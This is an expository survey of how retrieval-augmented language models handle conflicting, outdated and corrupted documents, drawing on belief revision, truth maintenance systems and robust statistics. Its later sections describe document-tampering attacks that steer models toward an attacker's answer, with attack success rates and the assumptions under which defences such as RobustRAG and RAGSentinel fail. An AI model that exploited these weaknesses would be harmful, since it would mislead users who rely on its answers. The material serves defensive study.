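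Some methods try to do without π by measuring how much a document changes the model's predictions. AdaCAD, for example, gives the document more weight when the change is large. But a large change shows only that the document and the model disagree, not which one is right. In the tests with Llama and wrong documents, the change averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. On questions that the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 70%. A developer would do better to check a sample of documents and estimate π directly.

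### Results from newer models

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested some newer models on a related choice. Each model answered a yes-or-no question from an excerpt about medicine, science or law. They then told it that another assistant, either anonymous or described as a specialist, disagreed. The other assistant offered no new evidence.

The accuracy of all five older models in the main test fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points after a specialist disagreed. Arithmetic explains why. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then changes 10% of its right answers, it loses nine. To break even, it must correct nine of its ten wrong answers. In general, a model with initial accuracy *a* gains only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right answers it changes.

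Four newer models answered a smaller set of 250 questions. GPT-5.6-terra changed its answer 6.8 points more often for a specialist than for an anonymous assistant, and its accuracy fell by 8.8 points after a specialist disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers and was the only model of the nine whose accuracy did not fall. Even when the arguments were identical, the four models changed their answers an average of 2 points more often if the argument was labeled as coming from a specialist rather than an anonymous assistant.

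The models did respond to stated reliability. Adding a note that the specialist might be wrong reduced how often GPT-5.6-terra changed its answer, from 13.6% to 9.2%. Writing "right 95% of the time" beside the patient's test and "70%" beside the letter might therefore help, though Tang and Lin did not test numbers like these.

None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Newer models may resist unsupported disagreement better, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that newer models up to GPT-5 were no better than older ones at giving more weight to reliable sites. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more informative test. It would ask each question with a genuine update, with a plausible false update, and with too little evidence, then count how often the model switches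 its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. A model could not pass just by switching more or less often than others.

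## Replacing outdated information

When a newer source contradicts an older one, either the old claim was wrong or the world has since changed. The "outdated information" category of the CONFLICTS benchmark covers only the second case. A system can often replace the old claim without knowing which happened, but it has to know before it corrects anything else based on that claim.

### Was the claim wrong, or has the world changed?

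Belief revision changes beliefs about an unchanged situation because new information contradicts them. Belief update changes beliefs because the situation has changed. The program should revise its beliefs if the 2009 letter was wrong when it was written, and update them if the patient has since lost the allergy.

The two operations can lead to different conclusions. Suppose another patient's old record lists an allergy to either penicillin or aspirin, and a new test finds no penicillin allergy. If allergies never fade, the program should revise and conclude that she is allergic to aspirin. But if they can fade, she may have been allergic to penicillin and lost the allergy, so the program can't conclude whether she is allergic to aspirin.

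The first patient's file doesn't show which of the two happened, but a figure for how often allergies fade would help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of allergic patients lose the allergy within 14 years and that nobody gains one. Multiplying the probabilities gives the weight of each possible history:

| History | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Never allergic | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.143 | 45% |
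| Allergic in 2009 but not in 2023 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.166 | 52% |
| Still allergic | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.009 | 3% |

When the calculation includes fading, the chance of an allergy today falls from 11% to 3%. The chance that the letter was right in 2009 is close to 50%.

It is better to mark an old claim as replaced than to delete it, because some questions depend on what was known in the past. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a medical negligence trial, where the court needs the medical knowledge that was valid when the doctor acted. If the system used only the newest sources, the court would be judging the doctor by knowledge that nobody had at the time. Language models are a poor substitute for a stored record of old claims. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), their accuracy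 on superseded guidelines was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current ones.

### The AGM postulates

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published conditions for rational revision, now known as the AGM postulates. K stands for a program's beliefs, including everything that follows from them, and P for the new information. K + P is the result of adding P and drawing every conclusion, even if the conclusions contradict each other. K ∗ P is the result of revising K by P. There are six basic postulates:

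| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ P contains all its own consequences | The program believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | P ∈ K ∗ P | The program accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ P ⊆ K + P | It adds nothing that doesn't follow from K and P together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬P ∉ K, then K ∗ P = K + P | If P contradicts nothing, it gives nothing up. |
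| Consistency | If P is consistent, so is K ∗ P | It ends up without a contradiction unless P is one. |
| Extensionality | If P and Q are equivalent, then K ∗ P = K ∗ Q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Under two more postulates, learning P and Q at once must give the same beliefs as learning P and then adding Q, as long as Q doesn't contradict the beliefs that result from learning P.

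The postulates rule out only some bad revisions. A program that forgets everything else whenever it learns something that contradicts its beliefs still satisfies all eight. Such a program would forget the patient's blood group on reading the allergy test.

Even a program that gives up as little as possible faces a choice. Suppose it believes A, B, and "A and B imply C", and therefore also believes C. It then learns "not C". Deleting C is not enough, because the other three beliefs would prove it again. The program can restore consistency in three ways:

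- give up A, and keep B and the rule;
- give up B, and keep A and the rule;
- give up the rule, and keep A and B.

Suppose the doctor reasoned in 2009 that the patient had a rash after taking penicillin (A), that nothing else had caused the rash (B), and that a rash with no other cause means an allergy (the rule). The 2023 test contradicts the conclusion. The program needs a ranking of its beliefs to choose among the three repairs. The doctor saw the rash, and the rule comes from a textbook, but B was a guess, so the program should give up B and conclude that something else may have caused the rash.

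Every method that satisfies the AGM postulates is equivalent to ranking possible situations by plausibility. When new information arrives, the program selects the most plausible situations in which that information is true. The postulates don't determine the ranking, so it has to be based on something else, such as the reliability of the sources.

### Should new information always win?

The success postulate makes the program accept whatever it learns last, which Perlis criticised as the recency prejudice. If the patient's test dated from 2009 and the letter from 2023, the program would conclude that the patient is allergic. Calculating from the sources' reliabilities would give an 11% chance of an allergy whichever came first, provided the patient's allergy status hadn't changed in between.

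One reasonable defence of the postulate is that it describes only what to do after deciding to believe a claim, but this leaves out the harder decision of whether to believe it. Logicians have therefore designed forms of revision that can reject new information. Screened revision rejects any claim that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. Credibility-limited revision accepts only claims that pass a credibility test, and selective revision may accept part of a claim. Merging combines two sets of beliefs without automatically giving either one priority.

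These methods have the opposite weakness of sometimes rejecting correct new information. If a hospital put the 2009 letter in the protected core, its program would reject every later test that contradicted the letter, however reliable the test. A safer core would contain only things that rarely turn out to be false, such as the rule that a patient has one blood group.

### Withdrawing conclusions that have lost their support

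Outdated information can remain after a program has removed every contradiction. For example, "avoid penicillin" doesn't contradict "the patient is not allergic", so a program that discards as few beliefs as possible could keep the warning after the reason for it has gone. A justification-based truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, solves this problem by recording the reasons for each belief.

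*Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of teaching notes from Temple University, explains how a truth maintenance system updates beliefs. The system labels each belief IN if the program currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. A belief is IN if it is a premise, an enabled assumption, or the conclusion of at least one valid justification. When an assumption changes, the system relabels the beliefs that depended on it.

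Suppose the doctor who wrote the 2009 letter finds that it was about someone else, and the hospital retracts it:

| Belief | Recorded reason | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2009 letter is right. | Assumption | IN | OUT |
| The 2015 summary is right. | The letter is right. | IN | OUT |
| The patient is allergic. | The letter is right, or the summary is right. | IN | OUT |
| Avoid penicillin. | The patient is allergic. | IN | OUT |
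| The blood group is O. | Laboratory report | IN | IN |

1. The system marks the letter OUT.
2. The summary's only justification was the letter, so the summary goes OUT too.
3. The allergy had two justifications, and both have now failed, so it goes OUT.
4. The warning against penicillin loses its only support and goes OUT.

The second step works only because somebody recorded that the summary's author copied the letter. Without that record, the program would treat the summary as a separate assumption and keep the allergy after the retraction. If a doctor had confirmed the allergy with a new test in 2015, the program should keep it, because the summary would have its own justification.

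A belief is OUT when the program has no accepted reason for it, even if the belief is true. A justification can require some beliefs to be IN and others to be OUT. But a rule that allowed penicillin whenever "the patient is allergic" was OUT would allow it for anyone whose allergies nobody had checked, so the rule should also require "the patient tested negative for the allergy" to be IN.

The system doesn't interpret the sentences it stores, so a programmer has to specify that "allergic" and "not allergic" contradict each other. When both are IN, the system can trace them back to the letter and the test, but someone else has to choose between those two sources. Beliefs that go OUT stay in the network, so the program can restore them if, say, the laboratory discovers it mixed up two samples. Other versions keep several sets of assumptions at once, which suits what-if analysis.

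If a letter reporting an allergy was wrong from the start, the program should retract it. If the allergy was real but has since faded, the program should leave the letter unchanged and record an end date for the allergy.

### A practical recency rule

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fact as a timeline of answers, each with a start and an end date. The right answer is the one whose period includes the date that the question is about. Most documents don't state these periods, so a system has to estimate them:

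1. Decide which date the question is about. It is usually today, but not in a negligence trial.
2. Date each claim by when somebody observed the fact, not by when the page appeared.
3. Look for an explicit correction, replacement or end date.
4. If there is none, compare the claim's age with how long facts of that kind usually last.
5. Among the remaining claims, prefer the latest observation, unless its source is much less reliable.

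The second step matters because a page published in 2023 may describe events from 2020, as *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out. A page from 2018 may also state a fact that stayed true until 2022. In the patient's file, the summary dates from 2015 but its evidence dates from 2009.

For the fourth step, Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained small models to predict how long a fact will stay true. On facts behind real search queries, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the actual duration, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. They then lowered a question-answering system's confidence whenever the time since its training exceeded the predicted duration, which cut the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy by 50–60%. The method flags answers that need checking but doesn't find new ones. *Chronofy*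 (2026) gives evidence less weight as it ages and fetches new data when the remaining support is too weak.

A blood group almost never changes, so an old record of one is nearly as reliable as a new one. An allergy can fade over years, and a drug dose may change in a day. If a system discounts every entry in a medical file for age at the same rate, that rate will be wrong for at least two of these three.

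### How recency rules fail

A new page can repeat old data. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes such pages. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an unreliable page from 2026 repeats an answer that was right only until February 2024. Another recent page names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier tests, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones. A system could pass those tests just by picking the newest page.

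Dates can also mislead when the content has barely changed. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that fixing a typo may reset a page's "last updated" date. They added invented dates to search results and asked seven models, all now old, to rank the results by relevance. The average date of the ten highest-ranked passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places in the ranking.

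Favouring recent pages in the search itself reduces outdated results but can also exclude current ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a search engine that held old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. Without any weight on dates, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When results were weighted towards recent documents, those figures fell to 70% and 50%.

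### Tests with outdated documents

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how one outdated passage affects answers. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding an outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading ones to 15%, even with a prompt to favour recent information. Llama-3.1-70B did better when the newest passage came first, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better when it came last.

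An outdated document can make a model answer wrongly even when it already knows the correct answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. It gave models one outdated document and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. In medicine, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt only presented the document. When the prompt told them to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The higher figures partly reflect compliance with that instruction, so the lower ones are better evidence of misplaced trust. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

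Ahmed and colleagues then changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the old document's advice was valid in one version and superseded in the other. When the prompt gave just the dates, four models changed their answers only slightly. When it also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 when the prompt used a sentence for this and in all 50 when it used a small table. Smaller models improved less.

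If its doctors have concluded that the 2023 test replaces the letter, a hospital should therefore write "replaced by the 2023 test" beside the letter rather than rely on the model to compare the 2009 and 2023 dates. It could also remove replaced claims before the model sees them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a simple filter that does this. Fetching facts this way takes about 2 seconds, compared with 16–18 seconds for systems that have a language model check or reorder them. Both methods depend on somebody recording the replacement correctly.

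Web search reduces the problem but does not remove it. On questions about fast-changing facts, Hu and colleagues found that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70%. To find out why models still failed, they reran the questions with only the correct documents, then with the other search results added back. For the two best systems, the main cause of failure was conflicting pages that misled the model after it had found the right evidence. The test itself also became outdated, and changes in the true answers caused 76% of the errors that the researchers found in its answer key and grading.

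### When a model knows the change but doesn't use it

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses are now in. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half the addresses in merged and renamed provinces when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses.

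When asked about the provinces themselves, GPT-6, one of the 14, correctly named the successor of all 29 that had merged under another name. A truth maintenance system records which facts depend on which, so it would have updated every address in those provinces. A language model has no such record. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes a related result from an earlier test, evolveQA, in which models often wrote an outdated answer even though they picked the current one when given a list.

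Some of the old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the divisions before the reform. When the questions used the new place names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

Putting a date in the question helped most. When 12 models had today's date in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and did not reason before answering, ten of them gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. When reasoning was on and the question began with "as of" and a month, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. But the date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to give a new province for some places that had not changed province, which lowered their accuracy on such places by about 20 percentage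 points. Tests of whether models use updated information should therefore include facts that have not changed.

### Answers that differ from day to day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The answers were often accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

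England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots gave that year on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said that some asylum seekers were paid £8.86 a week, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

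Gemini made a subtler mistake about how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took a total that ran to 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals but not those of 1 August. The source was current and the arithmetic was correct, but the figure included a day outside the period.

The daily differences could come from changes in search results, randomness in the models' answers or updates to the chatbots, and the published examples don't show which. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots give outdated answers. But the results do show that a chatbot can pass a test one day and fail it the next, so a developer should repeat questions about changing facts over several days.

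## Withstanding corrupted and biased inputs

An up-to-date input can still be wrong because a sensor fails at random, a source always errs in the same direction, or somebody alters a document on purpose. These problems need different defences. Combining many inputs reduces the effect of random faults but does not remove a bias they share. Somebody who tampers with inputs can choose false ones that look ordinary enough to pass a check for faults.

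### Random faults

Suppose five thermometers in one room read 20.1, 20.3, 20.2, 19.9 and 95 degrees. Their mean is 35.1, which is far from every reading. Their median, the middle reading in sorted order, is 20.2. If the faulty thermometer read 9,500 instead of 95, the mean would rise to 1,916.1, but the median would still be 20.2.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that can push a result arbitrarily far if they take extreme values. A single reading can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is close to zero when there are many thermometers. The median of five readings breaks down only when at least three are faulty, and for large groups the share is about one half. Fewer faults can still move the median, but only within the range of the good readings.

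Trimming, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest, which here gives 20.2. But if the thermometer reading 20.3 also jumped to 95, dropping one reading from each end would leave a 95 in, and the average would be 45.1. The median would still be 20.2. However, the median wastes information when no thermometer is faulty. With many readings and bell-curve errors, it needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally precise.

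If "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the median equals the majority vote. It tolerates one faulty entry out of three, but a single mistake in the patient's 2009 letter would corrupt two entries, the letter and its copy.

A system with only one sensor can compare each reading with a prediction:

1. Predict the next reading from the earlier ones, and estimate how far readings usually fall from the prediction.
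2. Divide the new reading's distance from the prediction by this usual distance.
3. Reject the reading if the result is above a limit, such as 3.

If the prediction is 20.2 and the usual distance is 0.3, a reading of 95 scores about 249 and the system rejects it.

A surprising reading may be correct. If a fire has started beside the fifth thermometer, its reading of 95 is the most important of the five, and the median hides it too. A lasting change can also lock the system into an error. Suppose a window breaks in winter and the room cools to 5 degrees within a minute. The system rejects the first cold reading, keeps predicting about 20, and so rejects all the later ones. To avoid this, it can keep widening the accepted range until it accepts a reading, or accept a sudden change that a second sensor confirms. It should also report rejected readings to someone instead of deleting them.

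### Systematic bias

If every thermometer in the room reads two degrees high, the readings agree closely and nothing in them reveals the error. More thermometers don't help. Let *b* be the shared bias, *σ* the typical size of each thermometer's separate error, and *n* the number of thermometers. The typical error of their mean is then

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*).

With a bias of 2 degrees and separate errors of 0.2, this is 2.002 degrees for five thermometers and 2.000 for five thousand.

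Calibration means comparing a source with a trusted reference. Melting ice is at 0 degrees, so a thermometer that reads 2 in it is two degrees high at that temperature. A second reference shows whether the error changes with temperature. If the thermometer reads 104 in water boiling at 100 degrees, the corrected temperature is (reading − 2) × 100/102. Calibration fails if the reference has the same bias as the source, as another thermometer from the same faulty batch might. It also needs repeating if the bias changes over time.

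Data can also be biased because of who or what it includes. Suppose a hospital asks 100 patients whether a drug gave them side effects. Only 20 of them are over 60, although half of all patients who take the drug are over 60. Side effects occurred in 10% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones, so the raw share is 16%. To correct for the age imbalance, the hospital gives each older patient a weight of 2.5 (50% divided by 20%) and each younger one 0.625 (50% divided by 80%). The share becomes 25%. The larger weights make the result noisier, and by the usual formula it is about as precise as one from a representative sample of 64 patients. Reweighting corrects only for recorded differences, and it can't restore a group that is missing altogether.

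When no reference exists, a system can look for sources whose errors have different causes. A liquid-filled thermometer is unlikely to share a manufacturing fault with an electronic one, so comparing the two can reveal a bias. Repeating the patient's allergy test with the same batch of materials could repeat its error, so a different type of test would give better evidence.

A set of documents can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection about 210 controversial questions. They scored each answer +1 if it favoured the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of those on a topic, the average scores of all four models shifted towards the side those documents favoured. Fact-checking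 would not have helped, because the added documents were accurate.

One defence sorts the fetched documents by the side they take, gives the model two in favour, two against and one neutral, and instructs it to avoid bias. This brought the average score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to 0, depending on the amount and direction of the added material. Sorting 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer with a graphics processor, and about 16% without one.

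An average of 0 doesn't prove that each answer was balanced, since answers biased in opposite directions cancel out. The fixed quota suits only questions where both sides have a reasonable case. On a settled question of fact, it would make a fringe view look as well supported as the accepted one.

### Degraded document collections

Real document collections accumulate typing errors, stale pages and clutter without anybody attacking them. In October 2026, Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, published a benchmark that measures how much each kind of damage matters. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test into short reference articles, and had a language model write 12 damaged versions of each, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The collection contains 182,546 documents. They then asked five models 700 of the questions, each time restricting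 the search to one kind and level of damage. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the three levels:

| Documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 77 | 87 | 83 | 42 |
| Undamaged | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Related but uninformative text | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 94 |
| Errors in numbers | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 89 |
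| A claim that contradicts the right answer | 89 | 65 | 51 | 42 | 32 |
| A plausible wrong answer in place of the right one | 75 | 50 | 52 | 30 | 27 |
| All versions mixed | 95 | 91 | 82 | 82 | 75 |

The five models perform almost identically with undamaged documents, but their accuracy differs by up to 48 percentage points when the documents contain wrong answers. A model's accuracy without documents doesn't predict its accuracy with corrupted ones. Qwen3-32B did better than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but with corrupted documents it answered only 30% of questions correctly, compared with 75% for Opus. All five models would have done better with no documents than with corrupted ones.

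In this condition, the search returned no undamaged document that could contradict the wrong one, so the model could detect the error only from what it had learned in training. In the mixed condition, about 79% of the fetched text was damaged, but two of the four kinds of damage don't introduce a wrong answer, and some undamaged documents were available. A developer who tested only a mixed collection would therefore underestimate the worst case.

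The severity of the damage made little difference overall. But for four of the five models, moderate contradictions did more harm than subtle or obvious ones. A language model assigned these severity levels and nobody checked them, so the pattern may come from how that model wrote the documents.

Llama answered 42% of the questions correctly without documents and 94% with text that was supposed to be uninformative, so many of these documents probably still revealed the answer. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of how models cope with irrelevant pages. Its finding about plausible wrong answers is more convincing, although a single older model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote all the damaged versions, and two of the models tested are also Claude models.

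### Tampering, and answering from each document separately

Tampering differs from accidental damage because the attacker chooses the false answer and writes the document to support it. Ordinary RAG puts all fetched documents into one context, where a single false one can affect how the model treats the rest. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested this on 921 factual questions by adding one tampered document per question to a collection of Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, reading ten passages at once, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly from the untampered collection.

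The same model was much more resistant in a system that let it write small programs to search and compare a larger body of text, where the attack succeeded on 24.4% of questions. Part of the improvement may come simply from seeing more untampered text. Korn also tried a debate among ten copies of the model, each with one passage, but the debate produced no answer to 41.4% of questions even without tampering. Some of these failures may be due to differences between Korn's version of the debate and the original method.

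Several agents are not a defence in themselves, because they may all read the same corrupted text and amplify it, as *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out. A stronger approach limits how much any one document can affect the result. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a method called RobustRAG, which works in three steps:

1. Give the model the question with one document at a time, and let it reply "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
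2. Discard the "I don't know" replies.
3. Count the remaining answers and choose the most common one.

Suppose that eight of ten documents support answer X, one supports Y and one is irrelevant. An attacker does the most damage by changing documents from X to Y, since each change cuts X's lead of seven votes by two. After three changes, X still wins by five votes to four, but a fourth makes Y the winner. In general, the leading answer is safe against *m* altered documents, whatever the attacker writes in them, if its lead is greater than 2*m*.

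If the attacker instead adds new documents that push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, the leading answer is safe when its lead among the remaining documents is greater than the number added.

Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each reply, keeps those that appear in enough replies, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords alone. It counts a keyword once per reply, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within a document. Another version combines the separate predictions for each next word. Each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of any one document.

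With one of ten documents corrupted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee the right answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short written answers, whatever the corrupted document contained. These guarantees are lower limits, and 51–72% of the short answers were right under the two attacks the researchers ran. The attacks succeeded on 3–15% of these questions, compared with 37–97% without the defence. The tests used small samples and models that are now old, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model.

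### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of altered documents, which depends on how many honest documents contain the answer. If only three of ten documents contain it and an attacker changes two of those three, the attacker's answer wins by two votes to one. Xiang and colleagues could not give any guarantee when half of the ten documents were corrupt.

The guarantee also requires that a tampered document affect only its own places in the search results. Some agents read one page and then decide what to search for next. A tampered first page could steer such an agent towards other pages by the same attacker, and all later votes would depend on that first page. Documents that copy one another cause a similar problem, because altering the original can change several votes.

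Separate votes don't correct the model's own mistakes either. The same model reads every document, so if it tends to misread a certain phrase, it may do so ten times.

Voting does not protect the patient's file, because changing one entry could reverse the result. Without the copied summary, the vote is tied. A hospital would do better to control who can edit the file and keep a record of every change.

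### Questions that need several documents

Suppose a user asks where a film's director was born. One document names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace. Neither is enough alone, so a model that reads them separately may reply "I don't know" to both. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single document can answer.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, later measured the cost on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need two documents. They compared RobustRAG with ordinary RAG and with their own method, RAGSentinel. The first three columns of figures give accuracy without an attack, and the last three show how often an attack succeeded when one of ten documents was false:

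| Model | Accuracy: ordinary RAG | Accuracy: RobustRAG | Accuracy: RAGSentinel | Attack success: ordinary RAG | Attack success: RobustRAG | Attack success: RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 57% | 68% | 60% | 30% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 55% | 61% | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71% | 55% | 69% | 61% | 34% | 11% |

RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16–21 percentage points. It also blocked fewer attacks than on simpler questions, probably because uncorrupted documents that don't contain the full answer on their own aren't counted in the vote, while the false one still is.

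The effect on accuracy varies between tests. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 55% to 44% with Vicuna-7B, but slightly raised it, from 55% to 57%, with Mistral-7B. Some of these questions may need only one document, or none if the model can already answer them without it.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. In the example, the first vote would settle who directed the film and the second where that person was born. A system could also put several documents in each group. In one of their tests, groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss in accuracy. But ten documents make only four such groups, so one tampered document spoils one of four votes instead of one of ten.

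### Later defences

Newer methods try to select trustworthy documents and then let the model read them together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) still obtains a separate answer from each document, but uses a small classifier to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher, on the assumption that attackers find it harder to get a page to the top.

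This works better for long answers, where keywords lose too much information. When Llama 3.2-3B wrote short biographies, another model scored them 73 out of 100 on average with this method and 56 with RobustRAG. With a tampered document at the top of the results, the scores were 71 and 53.

The guarantee in *ReliabilityRAG* covers tampering with up to a fifth of the documents, but only if the classifier rarely makes mistakes. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used was right on about 91% of ordinary test items but only 70% of deliberately difficult ones. In their tests, the method also discarded any document that was not enough on its own to answer the question, so it doesn't solve the problem of the film director's birthplace.

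PRA-RAG converts documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It forms every group of three from eight documents, finds the group closest to the majority of the others, and passes a weighted average of that group's numbers to the model. On one set of factual questions with Mistral-7B, it reduced an attack's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%.

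Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no false documents. With one false document among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only how far the combined numbers can shift, and a small shift could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

RAGSentinel applies the idea behind the median to documents. It measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate small model that reads the question. It then finds the geometric median of these changes, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and keeps up to five of the ten documents whose changes are near that point. When Quan and colleagues used a mean instead, attacks succeeded more often, and the method weakened more than with any other change they tested.

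Attacks with one false document succeeded on 3–11% of questions across the three question sets. With two, the rate stayed below 14%, but with four or more, the attacker's answers outnumbered the right ones. The method took about one second per question, compared with half a second for ordinary RAG and about three for RobustRAG. As the table shows, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 15 points of accuracy on HotpotQA without an attack. The guarantee also requires false documents to produce measurably different changes from genuine ones. Quan and colleagues don't claim that this is always so, and a deployed system can't check it without knowing which documents are false.

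Attackers can also target a system's method of resolving conflicts, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *PURPOSE*. A vote-counting guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the method, if its assumptions are true, whereas a low success rate for known attacks may not last. Quan and colleagues recommend combining such filters with continued monitoring of the collection and controls on who can add documents. These controls also make the vote safer by reducing the number of false documents that reach it.

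## What-if analysis of rival versions of the facts

A doctor can sometimes choose a treatment without knowing which documents in a patient's file are right. In what-if analysis, a system works out what follows from each version of the facts and checks whether the decision depends on which version is true. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the assumptions in dispute, such as "the 2009 letter is right" and "the 2023 test is right".
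2. Find the largest combinations of these assumptions that can all be true together.
3. Work out what follows from each combination.
4. Compare the results. Keep the conclusions that hold in every combination, and mark each of the others with the assumptions it needs.

The first three steps resemble the method of maximal consistent subsets, but what-if analysis also keeps the conclusions that only some versions support.

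### Assumption-based truth maintenance

A justification-based truth maintenance system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it has to relabel them whenever it switches to another version of the facts. The assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which de Kleer (1986) presented in *An Assumption-based TMS*, holds all the versions at once. It works alongside a second program, the problem solver, which knows the subject and draws the conclusions. Like the justification-based system, the ATMS only records which statements depend on which, without interpreting them. It uses five basic concepts:

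- An assumption is a decision to take something as true for the sake of argument. Here, L means trusting the letter and T means trusting the test.
- A justification records one inference, such as "if the letter is right, the patient is allergic".
- An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {L} or {L, T}.
- A nogood is an environment that leads to a contradiction. Adding more assumptions to a nogood always gives another nogood.
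- A label lists the smallest consistent environments from which a statement follows.

When the problem solver reports a new justification, the ATMS updates the labels as follows:

1. It picks one environment from the label of each premise and merges them into one set. It does this for every possible choice.
2. It adds the resulting sets to the conclusion's label.
3. It deletes any set that contains a nogood or another set in the label.
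4. If the label has changed, it updates every statement that depends on the conclusion.

If the conclusion is a contradiction, the ATMS records the merged sets as nogoods and removes them from all labels.

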